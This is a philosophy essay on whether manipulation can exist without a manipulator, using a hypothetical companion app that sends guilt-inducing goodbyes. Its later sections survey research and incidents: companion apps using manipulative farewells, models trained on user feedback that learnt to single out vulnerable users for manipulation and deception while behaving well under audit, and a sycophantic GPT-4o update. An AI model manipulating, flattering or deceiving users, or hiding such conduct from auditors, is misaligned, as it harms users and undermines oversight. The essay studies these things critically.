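Benn and Lazar also say that stochastic manipulation exploits the failure of a group's members to coordinate. One of their examples is the "Prime" badge on some Amazon products. Each customer who follows the badge may get a good deal, but together they help put Amazon's competitors out of business. This example stretches the meaning of "manipulation", because the customers may have reasoned well about what to buy, whereas the voters' fears got in the way of their judgement. Fishermen who empty a lake because each takes a sensible catch have a similar problem, though nobody has manipulated them.

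### The campaign behind the numbers

A bigger doubt is whether stochastic manipulation ever happens without a manipulator. Benn and Lazar are most troubled that it lets "small groups of savvy people" exercise so much power over everyone else. In the example, the campaign knew what it wanted and chose a message that would get it. The manipulator is hard to catch, because no voter could show that the campaign had affected her, but there still is one. Baron could accept the whole example. Benn and Lazar even think that the chance of success affects how gravely the manipulator wrongs each person, which makes sense only if there is a manipulator. Their account is structural in that it looks at the effect on a group, but somebody still causes that effect on purpose.

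We could try to remove the campaign from the example. Benn and Lazar say that the worst manipulation online comes from people who post lies and play on prejudice, and that recommendation programs send users to them because their posts hold attention. That case still involves human manipulators. Suppose instead that a news feed shows people furious but honest political videos because viewers keep watching them, and 5,000 voters in a million get so sick of politics that they stay at home.

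The numbers are the same as before, but it is much less clear that anything manipulated those people into not voting. The videos are in the feed because people watch them, and would still be there if everybody who watched them went on to vote. By the selection condition, the feed may have manipulated people into watching, but the lost votes are a side effect. A small chance of affecting each person and a large effect on the group aren't enough for manipulation, since a pollutant that gives asthma to one child in two hundred has both.

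### Injustice that only changes people's options

Political philosophers have a well-developed account of how a society can treat people unjustly without any particular person doing so. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She needs to live near her work, flats there are expensive, and she can't find the money for a deposit. The people she deals with are mostly decent and keep to the rules, but she may end up homeless. Young calls this structural injustice. Many people pursue their own aims, mostly within accepted rules, and between them they leave some groups in danger of domination or deprivation while others benefit. (Young thinks that the people who take part share a responsibility to change things, even if they are not to blame.)

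Sally Haslanger explains how a social structure can account for what people do. In an example she takes from Ann Cudd, a couple called Larry and Lisa have a baby and can't afford good childcare. Larry earns more, as men usually do, so Lisa gives up her job. The choice may be sensible for the two of them. To explain why women in Lisa's position keep making it, we have to look at wages and childcare, not at anything peculiar to Lisa.

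Neither Sandy nor Lisa seems to be a victim of manipulation. Their options are bad, but they may be thinking clearly about them. Claudia Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for influences that change something in a person's mind rather than in her situation. Other philosophers use the word for both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a hospital bed convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist on duty isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in with such a request. The man seems to have manipulated her too, although he has changed only her situation.

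But the man's plan seems to be the only thing that makes this case manipulation. If the officer had made an honest mistake about a man who didn't want a bed, the rules would have forced the psychiatrist to do the same thing, and nobody would say that anything had manipulated her. So an influence that only changes people's options is probably manipulative only if there is a schemer behind it. A structure without a schemer would then have to affect how people think in order to manipulate them.

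### Doubting oneself

Gaslighting does affect how people think. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938), in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. When something he is doing in secret makes the lamps dim, he lets her believe she imagined it. The philosopher Kate Abramson writes that gaslighters "chip away at people's sense that they can trust their own judgment". In a passage that Kirkus Reviews' *On Gaslighting* quotes, she also gives what amounts to Baron's reply, that "people gaslight, social structures don't".

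Many feminist philosophers disagree. Berenstain (2020), in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, defines structural gaslighting as conceptual work that obscures how structures of oppression produce harm. For example, doctors who attribute a group's poor health to its biology may hide the effects of bad housing, even if they are sincere. This definition doesn't require anyone to intend to make another person feel mad. But it also doesn't require anyone to doubt her own judgement, so some of what it covers may be closer to a cover-up, or just a mistaken theory, than to what the husband does in the play.

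Ruíz, in *Cultural Gaslighting*, also rejects the idea that gaslighting is a matter of chance events between individuals, and describes the mental abuse of women of colour and Indigenous women in North America as part of larger "design-of-distribution strategies" in settler colonial societies. Since strategies usually belong to somebody, this may be closer to gaslighting by a great many people than to gaslighting without a gaslighter. Pohlhaus (2020), in *Gaslighting and Echoing*, also develops a structural account, to defend people who resist oppression together against the charge that they aren't thinking for themselves.

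Manne (2023) offers the most useful version here. She points out that gaslighting is usually defined as making people feel crazy or irrational. In her view, people can also be made to feel *morally* defective for thoughts or feelings they are entitled to have, and recognising this helps make sense of purely structural cases. To convince a woman that she is imagining the lamps dimming, somebody more or less has to lie to her. But if everyone she knows admires mothers who never complain, she may conclude that her own resentment is selfish without anyone having said so.

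Suppose Amira asks her local council for help with her disabled son. The council refuses in a letter that includes the sentence "Many parents find that a firmer routine at home resolves these difficulties." The officials believe this, but Amira has had a firm routine for years. After the fourth letter she begins to wonder whether she is the problem, and she stops asking. No official meant to make her doubt herself, and none knows that she does.

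### More than harmful influence

Someone might object that "manipulation" now just means harmful social influence. Traffic noise makes it harder for children to learn to read, and poverty leaves people too worried to plan well. Society causes these bad effects on people's thinking, and they may well be unjust. But if they also count as manipulation, the word adds nothing to "harmful" and "unjust". The objection seems right about the voters who got sick of politics. It also seems right about Nina, since companies advertise to sell their products and would advertise just as much if it never tired anyone. It may also be right about Amira, depending on why the sentence is in her letter.

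Perhaps an official wrote it twenty years ago and nobody has looked at it since. If so, it would still be there even if it had made parents more determined. Its effect on Amira is harmful, and maybe unjust, but it is hard to see what calling it manipulation would add.

Or perhaps councils copy their letters from other councils that stay within budget. Parents who blame themselves don't appeal, and appeals are expensive, so councils whose letters include the sentence tend to stay within budget. After some years most councils use it, though none of them knows why it saves money. In that case, Amira received the sentence partly because it makes parents doubt themselves, whereas the effect of traffic noise on children's reading doesn't explain why the noise is there.

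The best answer to the objection is that a bad effect on people's thinking counts as manipulation only if it also meets the selection condition. Whether it does affects how the problem can be fixed. If the sentence is only a relic, one official can end the problem by deleting it. If it spread because it discourages appeals, a council that deletes it will get more appeals, overspend, and soon copy a letter from somewhere else.

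This answer requires a critic to have evidence about why a practice persists, not just evidence that somebody benefits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation closely resembles the Marxist idea of ideology, on which workers' false beliefs help to keep them in their place. In the 1980s Jon Elster complained that Marxists often showed only that a belief was useful to the ruling class and assumed this was why people held it. The same complaint would apply to anyone who called Amira's letter manipulative just because it saves the council money. To support the charge, somebody would have to find out how the councils chose their letters.

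## Whether there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer

Suppose somebody finds out how the councils chose their letters, and learns that the sentence about a firmer routine spread because it makes parents doubt themselves. Amira then has good grounds for calling the letter manipulative. It is less clear that anyone wronged her, since the officials believed the sentence and none of them knew why it saved money.

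Someone who thinks that nobody wronged her can argue like this:

1. To wrong someone is to breach a duty that one owes her.
2. Only agents have duties.
3. If an influence has no agent behind it, then no agent breached a duty by exerting it.
4. So the influence wronged no one, however bad it was for the person it affected.

The verb "to wrong" supports the first step because it needs a subject as well as an object. If a neighbour wrongs Ruth by opening her letters, he had a duty to her not to open them, and she had a corresponding right against him. She has no such right against the wind, even if it blows her letters open. The second step is plausible because something like a river, which can neither keep nor neglect a duty to stay within its banks, has no such duty.

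The conclusion is only that the optimiser's message didn't wrong Ruth. One can accept it and still say that something is wrong with her companion app, in the way that something can be wrong with an engine.

### Wrongdoers without blame

The argument above concerns wrongdoers, whether or not they are to blame. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. John Gardner, in *Wrongs and Faults*, calls him an extreme case of tragedy in the classical sense, "moral failure out of proportion to, or in extreme cases without, moral failing". Oedipus did something terrible to his parents, though there may be nothing to reproach him for. The adviser who sent Ruth the plea because of mistaken research is a less extreme example. Both are wrongdoers, so the argument is consistent with saying that they wronged someone.

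Erin Kelly's chapter *Reparative Justice* makes the second step look less secure. For Kelly, full moral culpability requires more than wrongdoing. It also requires the capacity to understand moral reasons and feel moved by them, and some wrongdoers lack that capacity. But if a man who can't grasp moral reasons can still do wrong, it isn't obvious why an optimiser can't. The best answer is probably that the man knows what he is doing to people, and that he could stop if somebody told him to, even if only fear of punishment would move him. Nobody can tell Ruth's optimiser anything. (A language model that follows written instructions is a harder case, though a washing machine also does what its dial is set to, and doesn't owe anyone clean shirts.)

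Releasing the program was wrong in Parfit's fact-relative sense, because on the full facts the people at the company ought not to have released it. One could also object that this makes them wrongdoers in the optimiser's version, but an act can be wrong in this sense without wronging the person it harms. Suppose a friend's phone call delays Ruth by a minute, and a falling branch then hits her. On the full facts he ought not to have rung, but he didn't wrong her, since he had no duty to keep her away from branches. To show that the company wronged Ruth, someone would have to name a duty that it owed her and failed to keep despite all its care.

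### Taking the manipulator away

Most explanations of why manipulation is wrong assume that there is a manipulator. We can test each explanation by comparing two messages to Ruth, one from the schemer and one from the optimiser, that have the same words and make her lose the same amount of sleep.

Harm is the easiest to test. Ruth loses forty minutes either way, so the harm is the same. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone thinks that harm is the full explanation, because manipulating people for their own good can seem wrong too. We can also harm others without wronging them, which Bowen and Goodrich (2025) take as a starting point in *In defense of no one*. For example, a baker who opens a better shop across the road may ruin her rival, but few people would say that she had wronged him.

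Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives a broader reason of this kind: manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake. The optimiser did this too when it replaced Ruth's decision about her own evening with the result of a search that did not factor in when she had to get up. Sunstein's other reason is Kantian: manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. A program with no manipulator behind it can still interfere with Ruth's agency, but it is hard to see how it could insult her.

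Whether the plea damages Ruth's autonomy depends on what autonomy is. Benn and Lazar write of a person's "decision-making power", roughly her ability to choose among her options, given her beliefs, in ways that advance her goals. Ruth's goal was to sleep, and the plea made her worse at pursuing that goal, regardless of what sent it. But someone who thinks autonomy means not being under another person's control will say that Ruth kept her autonomy, because nobody was controlling her. Philosophers of free will disagree in a similar way about the neurosurgeon and the brain tumour. De Marco and Cyr compare theories that focus on the manipulator with "bypassing" theories, which focus on how a change gets around a person's own capacities.

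Sarah Buss argues that autonomy has relatively little to do with why people shouldn't manipulate one another. In Buss's view, the target still makes her own choice, and an autonomous person wouldn't refuse all manipulation, since courtship involves a lot of it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure reduce autonomy because they get in the way of ends people have chosen for themselves. This reply makes the autonomy theory easier to apply to machines, which can produce false beliefs and pressure as well as people can.

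The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which manipulation supports the target's autonomy. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He was probably right to do it, yet an honest way would have been better. Perhaps this is because his tactic temporarily undermined her autonomy, even while increasing it overall. Now suppose that a support service's program sends Tonya a guilt-inducing message, selected because such messages stop people going back. An honest message would be better if it worked as well, and the same explanation applies.

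Robert Noggle's 2025 theory is also about what happens to the target. He thinks manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and is bad because mistakes are bad. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind or akrasia, which means acting against one's better judgement. Ruth may have made both kinds, by feeling guilty about a program that couldn't miss her and by staying up when she thought she ought to go to bed. These would be mistakes even though an optimiser induced them.

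The complication from the case of Janice and her father also arises here. Noggle's earlier definition, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* discusses, depends on whether someone's attitudes fall short of norms that the *manipulator* endorses, and an optimiser endorses none. So Noggle's explanation works for the optimiser only if the standard is Ruth's own or an objective one.

Some critics doubt that mistakes are bad enough, or bad in the right way, to explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation. That doubt is reasonable for the schemer's message but less of a problem for the optimiser's. If Ruth learnt where the line came from, she might well think only that a badly made app had led her into a mistake. Noggle's theory may be better at explaining what is bad about influence without a manipulator than what is wrong with ordinary manipulation.

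Claudia Mills's explanation doesn't show that the optimiser is at fault, although it looks like another that should carry over. She writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This describes the optimiser better than it describes any human being, since the optimiser has no other way of dealing with reasons. But failing to reason with someone is a fault only in something that could have done so. Nobody takes offence when an overloaded lift responds only to its passengers' weight.

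Kantian definitions of using someone merely as a means lead to the same result. Kleingeld reads Kant's prohibition as one about an agent's maxims and practical reasoning. Agents must, as a matter of principle, make their use of other people conditional on those people's consent. The optimiser has no maxims or principles. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, instead holds that one person uses another merely as a means if and only if she uses him as a means and thereby violates a duty she owes him. An optimiser that owes Ruth nothing can't meet that condition, even if we say that it uses her.

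Massimo Renzo's version is harder to classify. He thinks that a manipulator uses the target's own agency for his ends. In a 2025 article he argues that this is true even when the manipulator wants only what is good for her, because he still imposes an end on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether to pursue it. In the optimiser's version, Ruth's concern for others still works against her, but it serves nobody's plan. The company did want users to stay, and it profits from her forty minutes. Profiting from an outcome doesn't make it part of one's plan, but the company also built the system that kept her there. If wanting people to stay, and setting up a search for whatever makes them stay, is enough for imposing an end on them, then some of the wrong Renzo describes is still present.

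On Marcia Baron's 2003 account, the fault in manipulation is a vice, manipulativeness, and the optimiser has no character and so can't have vices. We can still say that an app steers people too much, but only in the sense that a radio can be too loud. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. Ruth may feel that she and her companion are friends, and friends don't use guilt to keep each other awake. But no friend has accepted those terms, because her relationship is with the company, on the terms of a customer.

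Disrespect also usually requires someone who feels it, though it can outlast the people who did. Suppose a hotel's booking software addresses a letter to "Dr and Mrs Hall", when Mrs Hall is the doctor and her husband is not. Nobody at the hotel has thought about her. She may still find the letter disrespectful, because the software repeats the assumption people used to make that the husband must be the doctor. The optimiser's plea doesn't pass on anyone's contempt in this way.

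Finally, Sophie Gibert (2023) thinks that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, but only when it infringes some other right. Her critics ask whether every clearly wrongful case infringes such a right, and whether we have independent reason to believe in the rights her view requires. To apply her view to the optimiser, we have to ask what rights Ruth had and against whom. If the company had promised its users not to contact them after eleven, the message broke that promise, however careful the staff were. If Ruth's only right was that nobody deliberately play on her guilt, nothing infringed it.

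| Why manipulation is wrong | What is left in the optimiser's version | Survives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The lost sleep | In full |
| Lost autonomy | Ruth pursues her goals less well, but nobody controls her | In part |
| Induced mistakes (Noggle) | The misplaced guilt and the late night, if the standard isn't the manipulator's | In full |
| Treating a person as a thing | A lever, with nobody who should have reasoned with her | Not at all |
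| Imposing one's ends (Renzo) | Her agency works against her, but for nobody's plan | In part |
| Disrespect | Nothing, unless a system repeats people's own contempt | Not at all |
| The vice of manipulativeness (Baron) | Nothing | Not at all |
| Breach of another right (Gibert) | Any right that someone else infringed | In part |

Only harm and mistakes carry over in full, and a misprinted timetable can cause both. This makes it harder to argue that the optimiser's message involves a wrong, because these two were the least like wrongs to begin with.

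### Two sides of the wrong

Benn and Lazar combine two of these explanations. They think manipulation is wrong both because it undermines the target's autonomy and because the manipulator places himself above her, treating her will as something he may direct. Placing himself above her is a kind of disrespect and an affront to equal relations between people. The optimiser's message only undermines autonomy, and it would be useful to know how much of the wrong that accounts for.

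Their argument about probability suggests an answer. They claim a successful manipulator wrongs his target more gravely the more likely he thought he was to succeed. The damage to her autonomy is the same however likely success was, but he shows her less disrespect if he thought it was unlikely than if he thought it was certain.

Benn and Lazar reason roughly as follows. A schemer manipulates Ruth by a method that nearly always works. He also tries to manipulate twenty-five other people by a method that rarely works, and succeeds only with Omar. Benn and Lazar think that when success is a matter of luck, succeeding can't be very much worse than trying and failing. So if he wronged Omar as gravely as Ruth, he wronged the other twenty-four almost as gravely. That is hard to believe, since they went about their day as if nothing had happened. Benn and Lazar conclude that he must have wronged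 Omar a good deal less than Ruth.

Suppose, as a simplification, that we can score the damage to autonomy (*a*) and the disrespect (*d*) and add them up. The wrong to Omar is *a* plus a small *d*, and the wrong to each of the twenty-four is the small *d* alone. The difference is *a*, which must be small for Benn and Lazar's argument to work. If the wrong to Ruth scores 10, the damage to her autonomy might be 2 and the disrespect 8. With a *d* of 1 for everyone else, Omar's score is 3 and each of the others' is 1. In the optimiser's version there is no *d*, so Ruth's score falls from 10 to 2.

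It falls to 2 however well the line works. The optimiser may have recorded that nine in ten users stay when they see the line, but recording that isn't contempt for anybody. The optimiser's message shouldn't be thought of as a very long shot, because a long shot involves some disrespect from the person who tries it, and here there is no such person.

One can resist this by denying that success makes so little difference. Most people think murder is much worse than attempted murder, even though the only difference may be that the murderer had better aim. Suppose the damage to autonomy scores 7, and the disrespect scores 3 for Ruth and 1 for everyone else. Omar then scores 8 and each of the twenty-four scores 1, which is easy to believe, because the twenty-four have little to complain about when nothing happened to them. Removing the manipulator now lowers Ruth's score only from 10 to 7. Benn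 and Lazar's argument therefore depends on how much success matters, and anyone who thinks it matters a lot can say that most of what was wrong with the schemer's message is also wrong with the optimiser's.

But a high score doesn't refute the argument that began this section. Someone who defends the argument can accept the 7 and say that, without a wrongdoer, it measures only how bad the message was for Ruth, not a wrong.

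### Ruth's claim on whoever controls the app

One reply to that argument is to start with Ruth and only then ask who owes her anything. Benn and Lazar define a claim as a fact about a person that can ground duties in others. A walker who has fallen into a gully has a claim to help even if there is nobody for miles. Nobody wrongs her by not coming, but the first person to hear her shouting has a duty to help because of her claim. Similarly, Ruth may have a claim not to lose sleep to irrational guilt, which would give whoever controls the app a duty to her.

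When the company breaches that duty depends on what the duty requires. Suppose the line first reaches Ruth on 1 March, and an engineer notices on 20 March what it does to people. If the duty is to take reasonable care, the company met it on 1 March and wrongs her only if it leaves the line in place after the engineer's discovery. But some duties are to achieve a result. A caterer who serves bad oysters after every possible check has still failed to give his guests what he owed them, and he will normally apologise and return their money. If the makers of companion apps owe their users a product that doesn't work on them in this way, the company had already wronged Ruth on 1 March and was a blameless wrongdoer, like Oedipus.

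It may seem unfair to hold a company to a duty that no amount of care could guarantee it would keep. But the company could have kept it by not letting a search program choose the goodbyes. (Which duties companies really have is a further question, and the answer may differ from one product to another.)

This is the most convincing of the replies, but it doesn't defend a wrong without a wrongdoer, because it depends on there being a wrongdoer, now or later. If the company closes and its program keeps running on a forgotten server paid for until June, Ruth has the same claim as before, but nobody is failing to honour it. Once the firm that owns the server finds out, it has a reason to shut the program down, whether or not the firm has done anything to her.

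### Reason enough to stop it

Someone could also accept that nobody wronged Ruth but deny that this matters much, since people try to prevent harm even when it involves no wrong, as when they salt icy steps.

In one respect, it is easier to justify acting against a bad influence when there is no manipulator. Many philosophers think that others may hurt a person to prevent harm only if he is doing something worse than causing it. Under what Bowen and Goodrich call the Wrong Restriction, he is liable to defensive harm only if he threatens to wrong someone. They would instead require that he be acting impermissibly, all things considered. Both views require a judgement about his conduct. Nobody has to judge the optimiser's conduct before switching it off, because it isn't a person who could be treated unfairly. The interests of its owners and contented users still count, but only as ordinary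 interests to be weighed against the benefits of switching it off.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, first argues that manipulation isn't wrong as such, because no wrong-making feature (he considers deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy) is present in every case. He then argues that it isn't bad as such either, because we need it to get along with other people. If Cohen is right, the reason to remove Ruth's message is that it makes her lose sleep, and calling it manipulative gives no further reason to remove it.

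His step from "indispensable" to "not bad" is doubtful, though. Pain is indispensable to a normal human life, since people who can't feel it injure themselves without noticing, but the pain a treatment causes still counts against it. Manipulation could likewise be indispensable and still bad. The guilt caused by the fitness app's "I waited for you all day" might be a small harm that the benefit of running outweighs.

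The more serious problem is that if the plea is bad but wrongs no one, enough good can outweigh the bad. Suppose that of every thousand people who see the plea, 950 find it sweet and fifty lose an hour's sleep. If only the totals matter, and the 950 enjoy it enough, the company should keep it. But if the fifty have a claim, the company can't answer them just by pointing out how much everyone else likes the plea. Ruth also seems able to complain on her own behalf. When she asks the company why its app played on her guilt, she is doing more than reporting a hazard, as anyone might report ice on the steps.

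If we would lose little by removing an influence, such as a shop's false countdown, knowing that it is bad is enough to justify removing it. But when many people like an influence that hurts a few, we also need to know whether those few have a claim against it.

### Injustice without a perpetrator

In 1971 a synod of Catholic bishops described the situation of the world as "marked as it is by the grave sin of injustice". Estlund (2020) quotes them and wonders how a system or a situation could contain sin. The difficulty also arises without theology, and he calls it the culprit problem: "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" If this question has a good answer for social structures, then the first step of the opening argument is too narrow, because a person could have a grievance that isn't about anyone's breach of duty.

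Suppose a village's law gives all the land to eldest sons. Nobody now alive wrote the law, everyone obeys it in good faith, and the daughters are poor. A drought could make them just as poor, but they have a complaint about the law that they wouldn't have about a drought. The obvious difference is that the villagers keep the law going and could change it. But then they have a duty to change it, and if they don't, the wrong has many wrongdoers. If nobody could ever have changed the law, it seems more like the drought.

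A defender of injustice without culprits can answer that the villagers have a duty to change the law *because* it is unjust, so it must have been unjust before any of them failed in that duty. This seems right. If so, an injustice needs no perpetrator, although it may need people who could put it right. Like the walker's claim to help, it is more than a misfortune even before anybody has ignored it. Whether to call it a wrong at that stage is partly a matter of words, but the daughters, unlike the victims of a drought, can demand a remedy.

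Klenk needs injustices of this sort, since he defines manipulated behaviour by the injustice that explains it. They are easier to find in Amira's case than in Ruth's. The councils could handle requests differently, and as things are, disabled children go without help because their parents have lost confidence in themselves. Ruth's loss of forty minutes' sleep is hardly an injustice, unless lonely people are regularly made worse off by a business from which others profit.

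Even in Amira's case, it isn't clear that the arrangement is unjust because it is manipulative. If the councils had put parents off with an honest form that took nine hours to fill in, her son would have gone without the same help. She would have had much the same grievance against the system, but no reason to say it had manipulated her.

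## Whether manipulation can be identified without knowing intentions

An investigator would find out whether Amira's letter is manipulative by comparing councils, reading old drafts and counting appeals. She wouldn't need to know what any official was thinking. If manipulation lies in a process or an outcome, she should also be able to judge Ruth's app by examining the messages, the training and the users, even if the company's staff refuse to discuss their intentions.

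Researchers who study AI systems have tried to identify manipulation more or less without knowing intentions. Some look for manipulative tactics in what a system writes, some look at the pressures that selected for those tactics, and some measure the effects on people.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Current methods mostly go back to two papers. In one, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four "axes", or features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include. They were interested in systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting them to.

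One axis is incentives. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward, the score that training pushes the system to increase. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what causes what. For Ruth's app, arrows might run from the message to her guilt, from her guilt to the minutes she stays, and from the minutes to the reward. Because this path passes through her guilt, the app has an incentive to make her feel guilty. Researchers can find this incentive without asking the designers what they wanted, but they do have to get the arrows right. If people stay because the plea annoys them, the path passes through annoyance instead.

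A system's recommendations also depend on the period over which it is rewarded. Suppose one video keeps a viewer watching for 10 minutes today and doesn't change her habits, so she watches for another 10 tomorrow. A second video keeps her watching for only 8 minutes today but gets her worked up, and she watches for 15 tomorrow. A system rewarded only for today's minutes will show her the first video, but one rewarded for both days will show her the second, because it yields 23 minutes in total rather than 20. Carroll and colleagues say that several platforms seem to be considering longer-term metrics, partly to get rid of clickbait. This could give their systems an incentive to change people slowly, which is harder to notice.

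A system can have an incentive to manipulate without doing so. A badly trained system may never discover that guilt works, and a system with random settings could plead by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent. In their sense, a system intends a result if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some goal, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. One test they discuss is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, for example, whether the app would stop pleading if guilt began to drive users away.

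That test would distinguish a real pattern from a fluke. But the shop's program with the false countdown would pass it too, since the program would have dropped the countdown if it had put customers off. Few people would say the program intended anything. The test seems to detect selection, which is useful, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks manipulation requires a mind.

Carroll and colleagues see problems whether or not a definition includes intent. If it does, there is no agreed way to measure it. If it doesn't, the definition may cover accidents, such as a system that is trying out random actions and happens on one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. (The selection condition would exclude this accident, because the reward hasn't yet made the action more common.)

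Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. The simplest way to measure it is to ask her. But she may be wrong about how the system works, and asking people whether an app tried to influence them encourages them to say yes.

Identifying harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a woman's support for a tax rises from 40 to 55 out of 100 during a year of reading a news feed. It would have risen to 50 if she had read no feed, and to 58 if the feed had shown her the same posts in order of date. So the feed raised her support by 15 points compared with where she started, raised it by 5 compared with no feed, or lowered it by 3 compared with a feed in date order. Whether any of these changes harmed her is a political question.

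### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The second paper is about text that AI systems write. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish process harm, which comes from how a system influences someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what she ends up believing or doing. They think that rational persuasion causes no process harm, though it can turn out badly, as when someone gives a parent good reasons to serve a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation, in their view, always causes process harm, even if everything turns out fine, because it damages a person's autonomy or her ability to think well.

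El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs without mentioning anyone's intentions. The output must be likely to change what people do, believe or prefer. It must do this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to make people's decision-making worse. A rater can apply this definition to a transcript without knowing who or what wrote it. But because the definition leaves out why the output was produced, it seems, like Barnhill's, to cover simple errors.

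They recommend focusing on process harm because people disagree less about it and it is easier to address. They also expect it to lead to outcome harm, since people make worse choices when something exploits their biases. If that is right, a company could count a model's manipulative tactics before release and roughly estimate the harm it would do.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues measured the tactics companion apps used when replying to a goodbye. The tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. This is the kind of evidence a process theorist wants about how the messages work, but it doesn't explain why the messages are there, which is the other half of the process view.

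The audit doesn't rule out a human who wanted people to feel guilty. A developer may have instructed a model to keep users talking. On Character.ai, where users create the characters, a clingy reply may come from a character that a member of the public wrote to be clingy. For three of the apps, the researchers chose at random among popular characters on the screen, and a character may be popular because it is hard to leave. The same transcript could therefore have resulted from deliberate design, optimisation or market selection.

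Their experiments measured the effects of five tactics, and the plea that Ruth saw was the weakest. The strongest was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." After it, people stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell. It worked by making them curious, and in a later experiment it worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

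Longer chats aren't necessarily a bad outcome, so a target-centred view requires more evidence than how long people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues found that enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person had said again that they wanted to go. That suggests that many of them were staying longer than they wished, although "I really have to go" is also a polite way to leave. Asking them the next day whether they were glad they had stayed would have come closer to Tarsney's test. The researchers chose the manipulative replies themselves, so the experiments show how such replies affect people regardless of who chooses them, but not who chose them for the real apps.

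How much people resented a tactic was a poor guide to how well it worked. The researchers showed 1,137 other people a short exchange from an imaginary company's app. Those who read the guilt plea were more inclined to give up the app, to warn others about it and to think the company deserved to be sued than those who read a neutral reply. The line about one more thing had none of these effects, though readers did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. An investigator who relied on complaints would therefore find the guilt plea, which kept people least, and miss the line about one more thing, which kept them longest.

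### What feedback rewards

To learn why a system uses a tactic, one has to look at how the system was made. Williams and Carroll (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to make language models more likely to produce the kinds of response that earned positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learnt to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learnt to identify and target those users, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

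This is the closest thing to a direct test of the selection condition, because the researchers controlled the reward themselves. Approval was enough to produce manipulative messages without a schemer to write them. The researchers suspected this would happen, so they were less innocent than the staff in Ruth's case, but their suspicion didn't teach the models to manipulate. The users were programs, so the experiment can't show an effect on people.

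Targeting makes manipulation harder for audits to detect. Suppose a companion app sends pleading messages only to the loneliest 2% of its users. An auditor who reads the chats of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of including none of those lonely users. An auditor who poses as a cheerful user making small talk might never see a plea, however often she repeats the test.

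Five months later, approval had a similar effect on ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. In late April 2025 its maker, OpenAI, released an update to the GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

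The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not test specifically for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Users' approval therefore favoured the sycophantic model both in training and in the decision to release it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

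OpenAI doesn't call this manipulation, but a process theorist could. Flattery tends to make people overconfident in their ideas, and the flattery arose partly because people approved of it. This case is weaker evidence of selection than the experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also published no measurements of how the replies affected people.

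OpenAI says the behaviour was unintended, and its published guidelines for the model discourage sycophancy. This is better evidence against deliberate manipulation than anything in the companion-app audit, though it comes from the company itself. The model's replies alone couldn't show whether the sycophancy was intended. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one user who thinks sycophancy is a side effect of training, and another who believes that companies choose it deliberately to keep people using their products.

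Newer work makes it harder to attribute every case of sycophancy to feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. That supports the view that feedback selects for sycophancy. But other researchers had reported sycophancy in models that hadn't yet been trained on preferences, though this result failed to replicate on OpenAI's models. If such models are sometimes sycophantic, they presumably learnt it from human writing.

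Sycophancy is also common. The same paper reports that 11 models protected the user's "face", or self-image, an average of 45 percentage points more than humans did. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

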